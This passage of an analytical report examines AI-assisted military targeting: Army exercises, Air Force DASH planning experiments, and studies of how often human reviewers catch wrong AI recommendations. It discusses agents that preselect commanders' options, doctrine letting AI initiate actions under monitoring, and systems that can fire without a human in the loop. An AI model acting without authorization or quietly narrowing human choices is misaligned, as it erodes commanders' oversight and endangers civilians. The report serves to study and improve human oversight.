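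Leonguerrero was chief of fires for the exercise, according to a caption in the U.S. Army's *SECARMY receives innovation cell brief during African Lion 26* (2026), so he was well placed to know. He was also the project manager for the office that brought the new technology to Morocco, which gave him a stake in its success. His baseline is an estimate of what an earlier headquarters might have needed, and the three-minute figure comes from a single case. CBS News doesn't say when the three minutes began or what the approving officer could see.

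The new process saved at least about two hours. Most of that saving probably came from no longer leaving targets in an inbox or having three sections type them into three systems. Chase (2026) writes in *Inside how SETAF-AF will turn innovation into capability during African Lion 26* that the headquarters was moving "from manual reporting to automated, real-time analytics". Leonguerrero said the change showed most clearly in faster decisions.

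The new process may also have lost some checking, depending on how much the old one included. If an officer used to spend two minutes looking at the target, that check could still fit into the new three-minute process. If staff spent 20 minutes confirming what the target was and who lived nearby, at least 17 of those minutes are gone, unless several people now do different checks at the same time, as they might with dozens of people in the room. The Army could settle the question by publishing how long each step took under the old process and the new one.

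Some of the waiting may also have been useful. A drone watching a house for two hours may show children coming home from school, whom three minutes of video would probably miss. Delay gives a late report time to arrive, or an officer in another section time to telephone with an objection. But a vehicle can drive away while staff wait, so the fast process is often safer for moving targets. Buildings don't move, so an army could keep an observation period for them and still automate all the typing.

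Maven's users in Morocco could question its data in plain English through Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon. This could greatly help an officer who has three minutes to review a target and can't search a dozen databases for a nearby clinic. But "No clinic found" may mean either that there is no clinic or that the data is missing one, and an officer in a hurry may not check which is true.

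Chase reports that troops at the exercise would fill in digital surveys on how each product performed, and that the Army would turn the answers into scorecards for more than 40 companies. Surveys are a good way to learn that a tablet overheats in the desert, but they can't reveal a wrong target that a soldier approved without noticing the error, because that soldier would remember the software as fast and easy to use. The U.S. Army's *Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (2026) quotes a sergeant major who said the testing "accelerated decision making and shortened the kill chain", without mentioning errors.

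### What soldiers would delegate

The people CBS News interviewed disagreed about how far automation should go. An officer who asked not to be named called AI a force multiplier that still needed testing and said, "I would never be comfortable delegating the decision that I hold as an officer." First Lieutenant Vincent Gasparri, who leads an innovation team in the 173rd Airborne Brigade, said he was somewhat apprehensive about autonomous weapons but thought mostly about his own soldiers. He estimated that in one drill, two robots had replaced about 40 people in breaching an enemy line, one of the most dangerous jobs in the Army. A person still operated the robot's machine gun by remote control, though the manufacturer said it could automate that too.

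General Dagvin Anderson, the head of US Africa Command, called the idea of AI taking over lethal responsibilities "ghoulish" and disturbing, but said it would be foolish not to adopt the technology because adversaries will.

Gasparri makes a strong case for using robots to reduce soldiers' exposure to enemy fire, but this doesn't require a machine to choose the target, since a remote operator is just as safe as a supervisor. Anderson's argument does apply to the choice of target, but it depends on the last few seconds of human review giving the enemy an advantage that outweighs the mistakes the review prevents. That may be true when missiles are incoming, but it is much less likely for an artillery strike on a target that staff have been tracking for an hour.

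Leonguerrero told CBS News that systems able to fire without a human in the loop already exist and save more time, but he wouldn't say whether anyone has used them in real operations. Removing a one-minute human check would have shortened the old two- to three-hour process by less than 1 percent, but it would shorten a three-minute process by a third. Removing the check therefore becomes more tempting as the software gets faster.

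## The Air Force DASH experiments: machine-made attack plans compared with human ones

In its exercises, the Army timed its software but seldom scored the recommendations against a person's. The US Air Force has done both in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments that began in Las Vegas in April 2025. In each round, developers spend about two weeks building planning tools alongside air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. The battle managers work through a simulated war with and without the tools. DASH involves no live fire, so it can't test a gun crew or a radio link. But the Air Force gives people and software similar problems and compares their answers, which helps to show what an officer reviewing a machine's plan has to deal with.

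### The three rounds of 2025

The first round tested software, built by four companies and an Air Force coding team, for identifying which actions were possible, permissible and desirable toward each object in a simulation, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. American and Canadian battle managers handled one scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the software. With the software, they took a seventh as long to make decisions on average, and the software made errors about as often as people did, according to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that hosts the experiments. The crews used the software second, so practice may explain some of the increase in speed.

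DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets, the job FIRESTORM did at Yuma. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, says in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the software ranked the available weapons when an order arrived and often gave reasons for the ranking. The final demonstrations compared crews using the tools with crews working without them on speed, quantity and quality, Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

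In the best-known result, given by Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, or alternative plans of attack, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But he warned in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

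The official account was more positive, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions could be right, because the software produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams and, at the same error rate, would also have produced 30 times as many bad ones. The only published score from that round is for one company, whose recommendations were about 70 percent valid. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

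British operators joined for DASH-3 in September 2025. The task was now to build a fuller plan, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The software took less than a minute, while the operators took about 19 minutes. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the operators' plans.

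She doesn't define those terms, name the judges or give the number of plans they scored. Claude's example suggests that a viable plan is one that would physically work, and a tactically valid plan is presumably one that an experienced officer would call sound. Neither standard establishes that the target has been identified correctly. In DASH-2, the task began with a target that someone had already identified, so an otherwise sound plan to bomb the wrong building could have passed.

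### Why the operators scored 48 percent

People and software made errors at similar rates in the first two rounds, but in DASH-3 the best tool scored twice as high as the operators. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained much of the gap. The organizers had deliberately pushed the operators "outside of their comfort zone". Most had trained for air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The operators had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered details.

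The software received the same documents, but the company behind the 97 percent score had first reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. This preparation was fair in the experiment, but in a war someone would have to repeat it whenever the data changed, and the time of less than a minute presumably excludes this work.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the operators as a whole, and a top score is partly luck. If all seven teams' tools had a true success rate of 90 percent and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the chance that at least one tool reached 97 percent would be about three in four. The Air Force hasn't published the other tools' scores or the best human crew's.

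The way the experiment handled weather may also have helped the software. Staff added weather to the simulation by hand, as airfield closures or delays, so the software may have had few chances to repeat the mistake with the infrared weapon. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs the AI made up, but that term doesn't cover errors such as overlooking a cloud. Even with the best tool, 3 percent of plans failed.

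So 48 percent is a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do in their own field, though it may be reasonable for when they are hurried and working outside it. That is when they would most want help from software, and they would also be reviewing its plans. Someone who can't write a workable plan for a jamming attack may not recognize a bad one. But checking is often easier than planning. For example, an operator who has forgotten a missile's range can look it up once a plan depends on it.

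The most useful measure of human review would be the percentage of workable plans among those crews chose after seeing the software's suggestions. If the best tool scored 97 percent alone, a score of 99 percent with a crew choosing would mean the crew was catching its mistakes, while 90 percent would mean the crew was rejecting good plans or spoiling them. The DASH-2 evaluators compared crews with and without the tools, so they should have been able to calculate this, but the published figures for workable plans describe the software and the operators separately.

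### What it costs to check ten plans

If a person needed two minutes to test each plan from DASH-2, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, while the operators wrote three plans of their own in 16. The software generated its plans in eight seconds, so review would take up nearly all the time. To finish in under 16 minutes, the reviewer would have to spend less than 95 seconds on each plan.

This comparison slightly favors the operators, because human plans need checking too. If a second officer spent two minutes checking each of the operators' three plans, their total would be 22 minutes, about two minutes longer than the software's. The commander would also have ten checked plans from the software, compared with three from the operators.

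But a commander may need only one workable plan, in which case the reviewer can start at the top of the list and stop at the first plan that passes. The times below assume that 70 percent of the software's plans are workable and that the two-minute check is always right.

| What the reviewer does | Average time, including 8 seconds for the software | Compared with 16 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
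| Accepts the top plan unchecked | 8 seconds | 120 times faster |
| Checks until one plan passes | 3 minutes | 5 times faster |
| Checks until three plans pass | 9 minutes | Almost twice as fast |
| Checks all ten | 20 minutes | A quarter slower |

The gain is therefore fivefold with a proper review and 120-fold only without one. The gain shrinks if the plans share a fault. If all ten rely on the same infrared weapon and cloud covers the target, the reviewer could spend 20 minutes rejecting them and still have no plan.

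Real checks also miss some bad plans. Suppose the two-minute check catches 80 percent of bad plans and a 30-second check catches half. A reviewer who accepts the first plan that passes would accept a bad one about 8 percent of the time with the longer checks and 18 percent with the shorter ones. The shorter checks would save about two minutes.

Software can do some of the checking. A program can easily check whether a weapon's sensor will work in the forecast weather, once somebody has thought to write the rule. People would then have more time to look for mistakes that nobody has anticipated, which take the longest to find.

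Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold speed gain per plan from Claude's figures, while Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Neither figure appears to include the time a person takes to choose a plan. The sevenfold gain in the first round does, because it measures how long the human-machine team took to decide. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person's work soon becomes the slowest part.

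### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH (the "M" stands for "Multi"), which linked the three functions from the earlier rounds. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that one tool proposed actions against a target, another ranked weapons for each action, and a third added the support that each pairing would need. Different companies built the tools, and members of the Space Force worked alongside the airmen.

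Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the software they completed five or six in the same time. That is about ten minutes per tasking, enough to check four or five plans at two minutes each. These figures are one captain's estimate, and his team had also had a week to practice. The analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop, and the resulting article, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, contains no figures for how many plans were workable.

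Linking tools makes those figures more important, because errors accumulate. If each of the three steps is right 97 percent of the time and any mistake spoils the plan, 91 percent of the finished plans will work. At 90 percent per step, 73 percent of plans will work, and at 70 percent, about a third will.

The reviewer may also struggle to tell which program caused a fault. The developers gave every company's software the same interface, which makes the tools easier to learn but makes it harder to notice if one company's program tends to ignore fuel or overrate a certain missile. A label naming the program behind each recommendation would help.

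Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH round in which the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. A plan might therefore comply with the rules when the software produces it but not when the officer approves it. Crews and developers saw measurements of their process as soon as each trial ended, so the Air Force may well have data on how long people spent reviewing. It hasn't published any of that data from this round or a score for the plans.

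### Target options within seconds

The Pentagon is already taking the same approach beyond the laboratory. On June 25, 2026, it announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). The agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project builds on Palantir's work on Maven and also involves Lumbra, a newer company. The regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners.

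The department stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. But the agents will decide which of their findings to present as options. In the announcement, the department promised rigorous testing but gave no accuracy figure or estimate of how long a commander will need to check an option.

MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will include "predictive targeting". If this means forecasting where a target will be, the reviewer's job becomes harder, because the forecast can't be checked against camera footage until the predicted time.

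Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several concerns about agents in general, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model can do only so much computation for each word fragment it produces, so it can't avoid making things up when a task is too complex. An agent can get around part of this limit by passing the calculation to an ordinary program, such as a route planner. Sikka's argument is therefore a good reason to test the agents on hard problems, but it doesn't prove they will fail.

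Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Defense One that he had watched them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worried about a confident agent without a "leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". The logbook is especially important for review because an option that appears within seconds may draw on hundreds of reports. Without a record of which ones the agent used, a commander can only judge whether the result sounds plausible.

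An intelligence security official at the Defense Department, who doesn't work on Agent Network, said that many offices were enthusiastically deploying agents but that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge. If the department can't tell which agents are unreliable, a commander who sees only their output is unlikely to be able to tell either.

Human control of such tools may also loosen. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. At a Washington hearing on September 16, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

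### Whether a longer menu improves the choice

Ohlund wants computers to consider every possible combination of forces so that staff can present commanders with the "highest quality menu of decisions". A longer menu can help. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance plane. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. If the software adds the satellite to his list, it has improved his decision even if he ignores everything else it suggests.

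But Mucheberger also said he lacks the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he is least able to check the suggestions that add most to his own ideas.

A long list of plans may also leave out the most important choice, which is whether to attack at all. The DASH-2 tools started with a target and looked for the best way to destroy it. Ten plans could differ in aircraft, weapon and route and still all end in an attack. An officer comparing them is likely to ask which is best, and less likely to consider not attacking or waiting an hour for another look. The software from the first round could in principle prompt an officer to consider those options, because it assessed whether an action was permissible and desirable. In MASH, however, that step came first, and the later tools built on its result.

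The software's ranking narrows the officer's choice further. Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking 300 plans at two minutes each would take ten hours. An officer who reads only the ten plans the software ranks highest still makes the final decision, but sees about 3 percent of the options.

The Air Force could use its next simulation to measure how much the ranking influences crews' choices by showing several crews the same equally good plans in different orders. If most crews picked whichever plan came first, the ranking would be determining much of their choice. It could also have some crews sketch a plan before seeing the software's, as the V Corps planners did in 2025. The published results don't include how often operators passed over the top plan, rejected the whole list or decided not to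 attack.

A simpler improvement would be to put "keep watching" and "do not attack" on every list, with the likely drawbacks of each. An officer with doubts could then choose one of these instead of having to reject everything the software offered.

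## The West Point experiment: whether reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

The DASH results compare people's plans with the software's, but they don't include how often people rejected a bad plan they were shown. To measure that, a researcher has to give reviewers advice known to be wrong and count how many follow it. Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin did this with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025 and published the results in *What is Human in Judgment?*. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as members of the public did. The paper's numbers don't support its other conclusion, that the two groups rejected good advice equally often.

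### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The cadets came from a required course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 of them and offered a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course points. The 236 who completed the survey took a median of 12 minutes.

Each cadet had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they learned whether their answers were right. They then judged ten more pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five of these showed enough of the aircraft for a careful person to work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

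After answering, the cadet usually received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong regardless of the description. In about one round in nine, the cadet got no advice and no chance to change the answer.

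Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. For the comparison, the researchers used the 702 who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

### What the percentages count

The main results cover only the easier rounds, because in the harder ones nobody could fully check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
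| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Modelled share when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. About half the advice was wrong, and counting only those rounds roughly doubles the rates, to 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The higher rates are a better measure of how often reviewers miss a wrong recommendation, because they leave out rounds in which there was none to catch. They come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Cadets made only 20 errors, so their 8.3 percent has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

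The paper also reports algorithm aversion, which it defines as rejecting correct AI advice, in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's. Most of the cadets' "rejections" were probably cases in which the advice agreed with the cadet. If they were all real rejections, cadets rejected correct advice 11 times as often as they followed wrong advice, which would be a serious problem for any army buying targeting software.

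The number of rounds shows why. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, about 524 of those rounds should have included it. The 516 rounds in the paper must therefore be nearly all of them, although its text describes selecting the rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of the 516. If all 229 cases of "aversion" were refusals to fix a mistake, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89 percent of those 258 rounds. But they got 77 percent right in practice, and would have got 50 percent right by guessing.

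The researchers probably counted participants as following the advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms.

The real rate of refusal can only be estimated. If the cadets did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, they started right in about 199 of the 258 rounds and wrong in 59. They refused the correction in about 30 of those 59, or roughly half. This estimate depends heavily on the number of rounds with correct advice, which the paper doesn't give exactly. If it was 240, the cadets would have refused 80 percent of good corrections, and if it was 270, about a third.

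So the counts don't show that cadets and the public were equally averse, or that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The paper acknowledges a related weakness, that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the software.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula connects these rates to a target list:

**errors passed = targets × share wrong × share of errors the reviewer misses**

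If 5 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong, the reviewer has 50 errors to catch. At the cadets' miss rate of 8.3 percent, the reviewer would miss about four of them, and at the public's rate of 18.2 percent, about nine.

But both rates count only people who started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. They leave out anyone who started with a wrong answer that the AI's wrong advice confirmed. In a command post, those wrong targets would also go forward. The cadets' practice scores suggest they started wrong about 23 percent of the time, so they probably missed closer to 31 percent of the AI's errors.

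| Reviewer | Share of errors missed | Errors passed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets, counting only changed answers | 8.3% | 4 |
| Public, counting only changed answers | 18.2% | 9 |
| Cadets, adding their own mistakes | About 31% | About 16 |
| Someone who approves everything | 100% | 50 |

Even 16 missed errors may be too low an estimate. In the experiment, wrong advice was as likely to come with a clear picture as with a confusing one, but real software tends to fail on pictures that people also find hard, such as one of a launcher under a net. If the cadets' first identification had been wrong for half of the images that the software misidentified, they would have missed about 28 of the 50 errors.

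### Why the cadets did better

West Point's training may explain the difference between cadets and the public, but the researchers write that they can't prove it. They compared two existing groups and didn't train anyone. All cadets study military technology and decision-making, whatever their major, and they scored 0.41 on an index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence that cadets can learn to be skeptical.

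The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public respondents lived in nine countries. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree. The timing may explain some of that difference, because by 2025 many more people had seen a chatbot present a wrong answer as fact.

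The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got 52 percent right in practice, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, especially from an adviser described as extensively tested. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of this difference.

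The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. (The paper gives overall rates about twice as high in its tables as in its text, without explanation, so the comparison is more reliable than the levels.) The authors see this as good calibration, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets knew. But in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the "untested" one. Announcing that targeting software has passed its tests could make officers accept more of its recommendations, even in a theater where it works badly.

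The cadets responded almost the same way whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Their mistakes may therefore come from taking advice in general. If so, a wrong AI label would be just as persuasive if an analyst presented it as his own.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) analyzed responses from all 9,000 members of the public and found that reliance on AI first rises with knowledge of AI and then falls. People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for those who knew a bit more and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

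These rates include changes from wrong to right, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. The accuracy of decisions to change an answer is more useful. Among people who did poorly during practice, it rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 as AI background increased. We can't learn much about experts from the study, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

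### A harder test for the reviewer

The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a Maven user sees the yellow box first. The cadets also had no gun crew waiting for them, and nobody was at risk if they were wrong. Real danger might make reviewers more careful or more hurried, and the experiment can't show which. On average, each cadet received wrong AI advice in an easier round only about once, so the results can't show how a reviewer performs six hours into a shift.

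In one respect the cadets had a harder job than a real reviewer, who can say "I don't know" and ask for another look. They had to choose between "friendly" and "enemy".

The experiment didn't test missed warnings, where a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger, in which AI-enabled workflows narrow the options before a commander knows there was a choice. That couldn't happen to the cadets, who always saw the aircraft they were judging.

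Two decades earlier, Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had tested a task closer to time-critical targeting. The US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could change targets in flight, and it expected to launch up to 128 in one strike. When a new target appeared, someone would have to choose quickly which missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain describe giving this job to 64 engineering students after about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz.

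Each student worked from a printed table of missiles and targets, once with the computer's ranking of the missiles and once without. For half of them, the briefing that went with the ranking included intelligence that the algorithm couldn't take into account and that made its top choice wrong. Students decided faster with the ranking but weren't significantly more accurate overall. When the ranking was wrong, more of them chose the wrong missile (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40).

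In this experiment, the reviewer had information that the software lacked, which is the main reason to have a person in a command post. Many students followed the wrong recommendation even though they had the information they needed to reject it. They took no longer over a wrong recommendation than a right one, so a commander can't assume that staff will hesitate when a recommendation is wrong.

Cummings later studied time pressure with other colleagues, including Boussemart and Donmez. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* reports on 16 people, mostly MIT students, who had five minutes to match missiles to missions. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. This doubled the odds that participants would call on the software for help, but their plans were not significantly better or worse. With so few participants, the experiment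 could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The best score under pressure came from a participant who had the software redo the whole plan and then reassigned two missiles himself. That is a good way to use such a tool, but it worked partly because the software's plans always met basic constraints, such as having the right warhead, and participants knew this. An officer reviewing target labels has no guarantee that the software's output meets even basic requirements.

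### When the software is almost always right

The West Point advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted people in about half of the rounds, which would make people wary. Good targeting software would seldom contradict a competent analyst. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

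People may stop looking when the software is usually right. But rare errors are also harder for a fully attentive reviewer to catch. Suppose a picture has an odd feature that is ten times as common among misidentified targets as among real ones. The less often the software is wrong, the less this feature should worry the reviewer.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Chance that the odd-looking one is wrong |
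|---|---|
| 50%, as at West Point | 91% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 5% |

A reviewer who rejects only targets that are more likely wrong than right would reject the odd-looking target in the first case and approve it in the other two. To reject it at a 5 percent error rate, the reviewer would have to consider a mistaken strike about twice as bad as losing a real target, and at 0.5 percent, about 20 times as bad. Many people would accept that last ratio if the mistake might kill a family, but a reviewer is unlikely to apply it unless the commander has set it in advance, because 19 out of 20 such refusals would otherwise look timid afterwards.

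Better software should still reduce total errors. If the error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the software makes five wrong recommendations per 1,000 targets instead of 50. If the reviewer then misses half of them instead of 8.3 percent, that is two or three missed errors, compared with four before. But if the army uses the better software to process 5,000 targets in the same period, 25 recommendations will be wrong and the reviewer will miss 12 or 13.

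### Soldiers who distrust the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a newer and much larger study published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite of automation bias. Its participants, 2,015 Israeli military personnel, used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the software's output reduced the aversion.

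In a 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a researcher describes what appears to be the same work. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The researcher fairly objects that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. The participants were military personnel deciding whether to approve a strike, so they are a better guide to how people in a command post would behave than students or the general public.

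An officer can approve fewer strikes without getting better at catching the wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and he refuses a fifth of the 1,000 at random, he will on average refuse 190 correct recommendations and only 10 wrong ones, and approve the other 40 wrong ones. Explanations that make officers more willing to approve strikes are useful if the extra approvals go to real targets, but harmful if they are just as convincing when the software is wrong.

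Aversion may also fade with use. The artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" had started as a skeptic. An experiment can measure a soldier's first reaction to a system, but that reaction may change after six months of mostly correct recommendations.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko asked what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, which is different from whether they would notice a wrong target.

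Distrusting a system when it is right can also kill people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Horowitz and Kahn give a 2003 example of trusting a system too much, in which two accidents with Patriot air-defense missiles killed three people. The system's tracking and identification had failed, and the units habitually defaulted to its automatic settings.

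### Answering before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make the reviewer identify the target before the software's label appears. The West Point experiment can't show whether this works, because every participant answered before seeing the label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* provides more relevant evidence. It found that when people saw a model's suggestions before labeling, their labels shifted toward those suggestions.

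This remedy doesn't take much time. Ten seconds for each of 1,000 targets is 10,000 seconds, or about 14 percent of a 20-person cell's working time in an hour. Disagreements between the person and the software are harder to handle. Letting the person decide would lose many good corrections, since the cadets may have refused about half of those they received. It would be better to send each disagreement to someone else for a slower look.

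Suppose the software is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer is as accurate as the cadets were in practice, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. They would disagree on about 257 of 1,000 targets, including 38 or 39 of the software's 50 errors. The rest would get through because the reviewer had made the same mistake. A reviewer who was right 95 percent of the time would catch more of the errors, 47 or 48, and create less extra work, because they would disagree with the software on only 95 targets.

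V Corps came closest to trying this in May 2025, when it compared its planners with CamoGPT, but that trial tested planning strikes, not identifying targets. In the published accounts of Maven and Ivy Sting 2, the software labels the target first.

### Planting errors and slowing down

Another option is to plant known errors among the real recommendations. This would measure how many errors a reviewer catches and also make errors more common. If the software is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, adding about 47 planted errors to every 1,000 recommendations would raise the share of wrong ones to 5 percent. The chance that an odd-looking target was wrong would then rise from 5 percent to 34 percent, giving the reviewer good reason to stop and check.

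Planted errors would work only if they resembled the software's real ones. If they were obvious, reviewers would learn to spot them and still miss the real errors. A simulator is the safest place to begin. Kahn and her colleagues have shown that the method works in a survey. No published account of the exercises from Yuma to Capstone 6 mentions planted errors.

The Army could also give doubtful targets more time. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes a controller that would use the software's confidence in each detection and the level of risk the commander will accept to determine whether an analyst must inspect the detection again or it can go straight to the next step. A person would always make the final decision to fire.

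This could be a good use of limited time. A cell of 20 people reviewing 1,000 targets in an hour has 72 seconds of staff time per target. If it spent 30 seconds on each of the 800 targets that the software was most confident about, it would have four minutes for each of the other 200.

However, analysts would spend less than half as much time on the software's confident mistakes as they do now. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that analysts search some of the sensor data without cues from the software, to find targets it has missed. Analysts could check a random sample of its confident detections in the same way.

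Lowrance and colleagues justify skipping the earlier inspection partly by pointing to the human check at the end, but the officer who makes that check may assume that someone has already inspected the target. The controller would also skip more inspections when the commander accepts more risk, which is likely to be when the staff are busiest.

Major General Ellis described something like this at Ivy Sting 2. The division hasn't published how many cases it handled this way or whether the extra review caught any errors.

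### Removing the recommendation, and training the reviewer

Cummings and Guerlain chose a simpler remedy for the next Tomahawk prototype. The software would still work out which missiles could reach the new target, but would no longer recommend one. They cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice in flight. Accurate advice improved the pilots' performance, but when the advice was wrong, they did worse than pilots without the aid. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display information rather than tell people what to do.

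FIRESTORM and the DASH tools, by contrast, ranked weapons for the user. Dropping the ranking would be a serious problem when there are thousands of possible pairings, because people can't search them all. Withholding the software's answer would be much less of a problem for identification, where Maven could show a box around the vehicle without a label until the analyst had named it.

Training is the remedy that armies mention most, and V Corps relies on it in Project Talon. The West Point results are consistent with training helping, but they can't establish that it does. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compared Airbus and Boeing aircraft and found that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. A short course might do harm if it moved soldiers from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, the level at which Horowitz and Kahn found the most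 reliance. However, their survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

CSET also recommends qualification standards for users. A standard for targeting staff could include a minimum share of wrong recommendations that they must catch. A trainee would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted errors to show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. If 5 percent of the recommendations in the test were wrong, the trainee would have to review 580 recommendations, which would take a little over an hour and a half at ten seconds each.

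## Gaza and Iran: machine-assisted target review in combat

Reviewers have many more chances to approve a wrong target in war than on a firing range, where wrong targets are rare. The crews in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns made opposite mistakes under time pressure.

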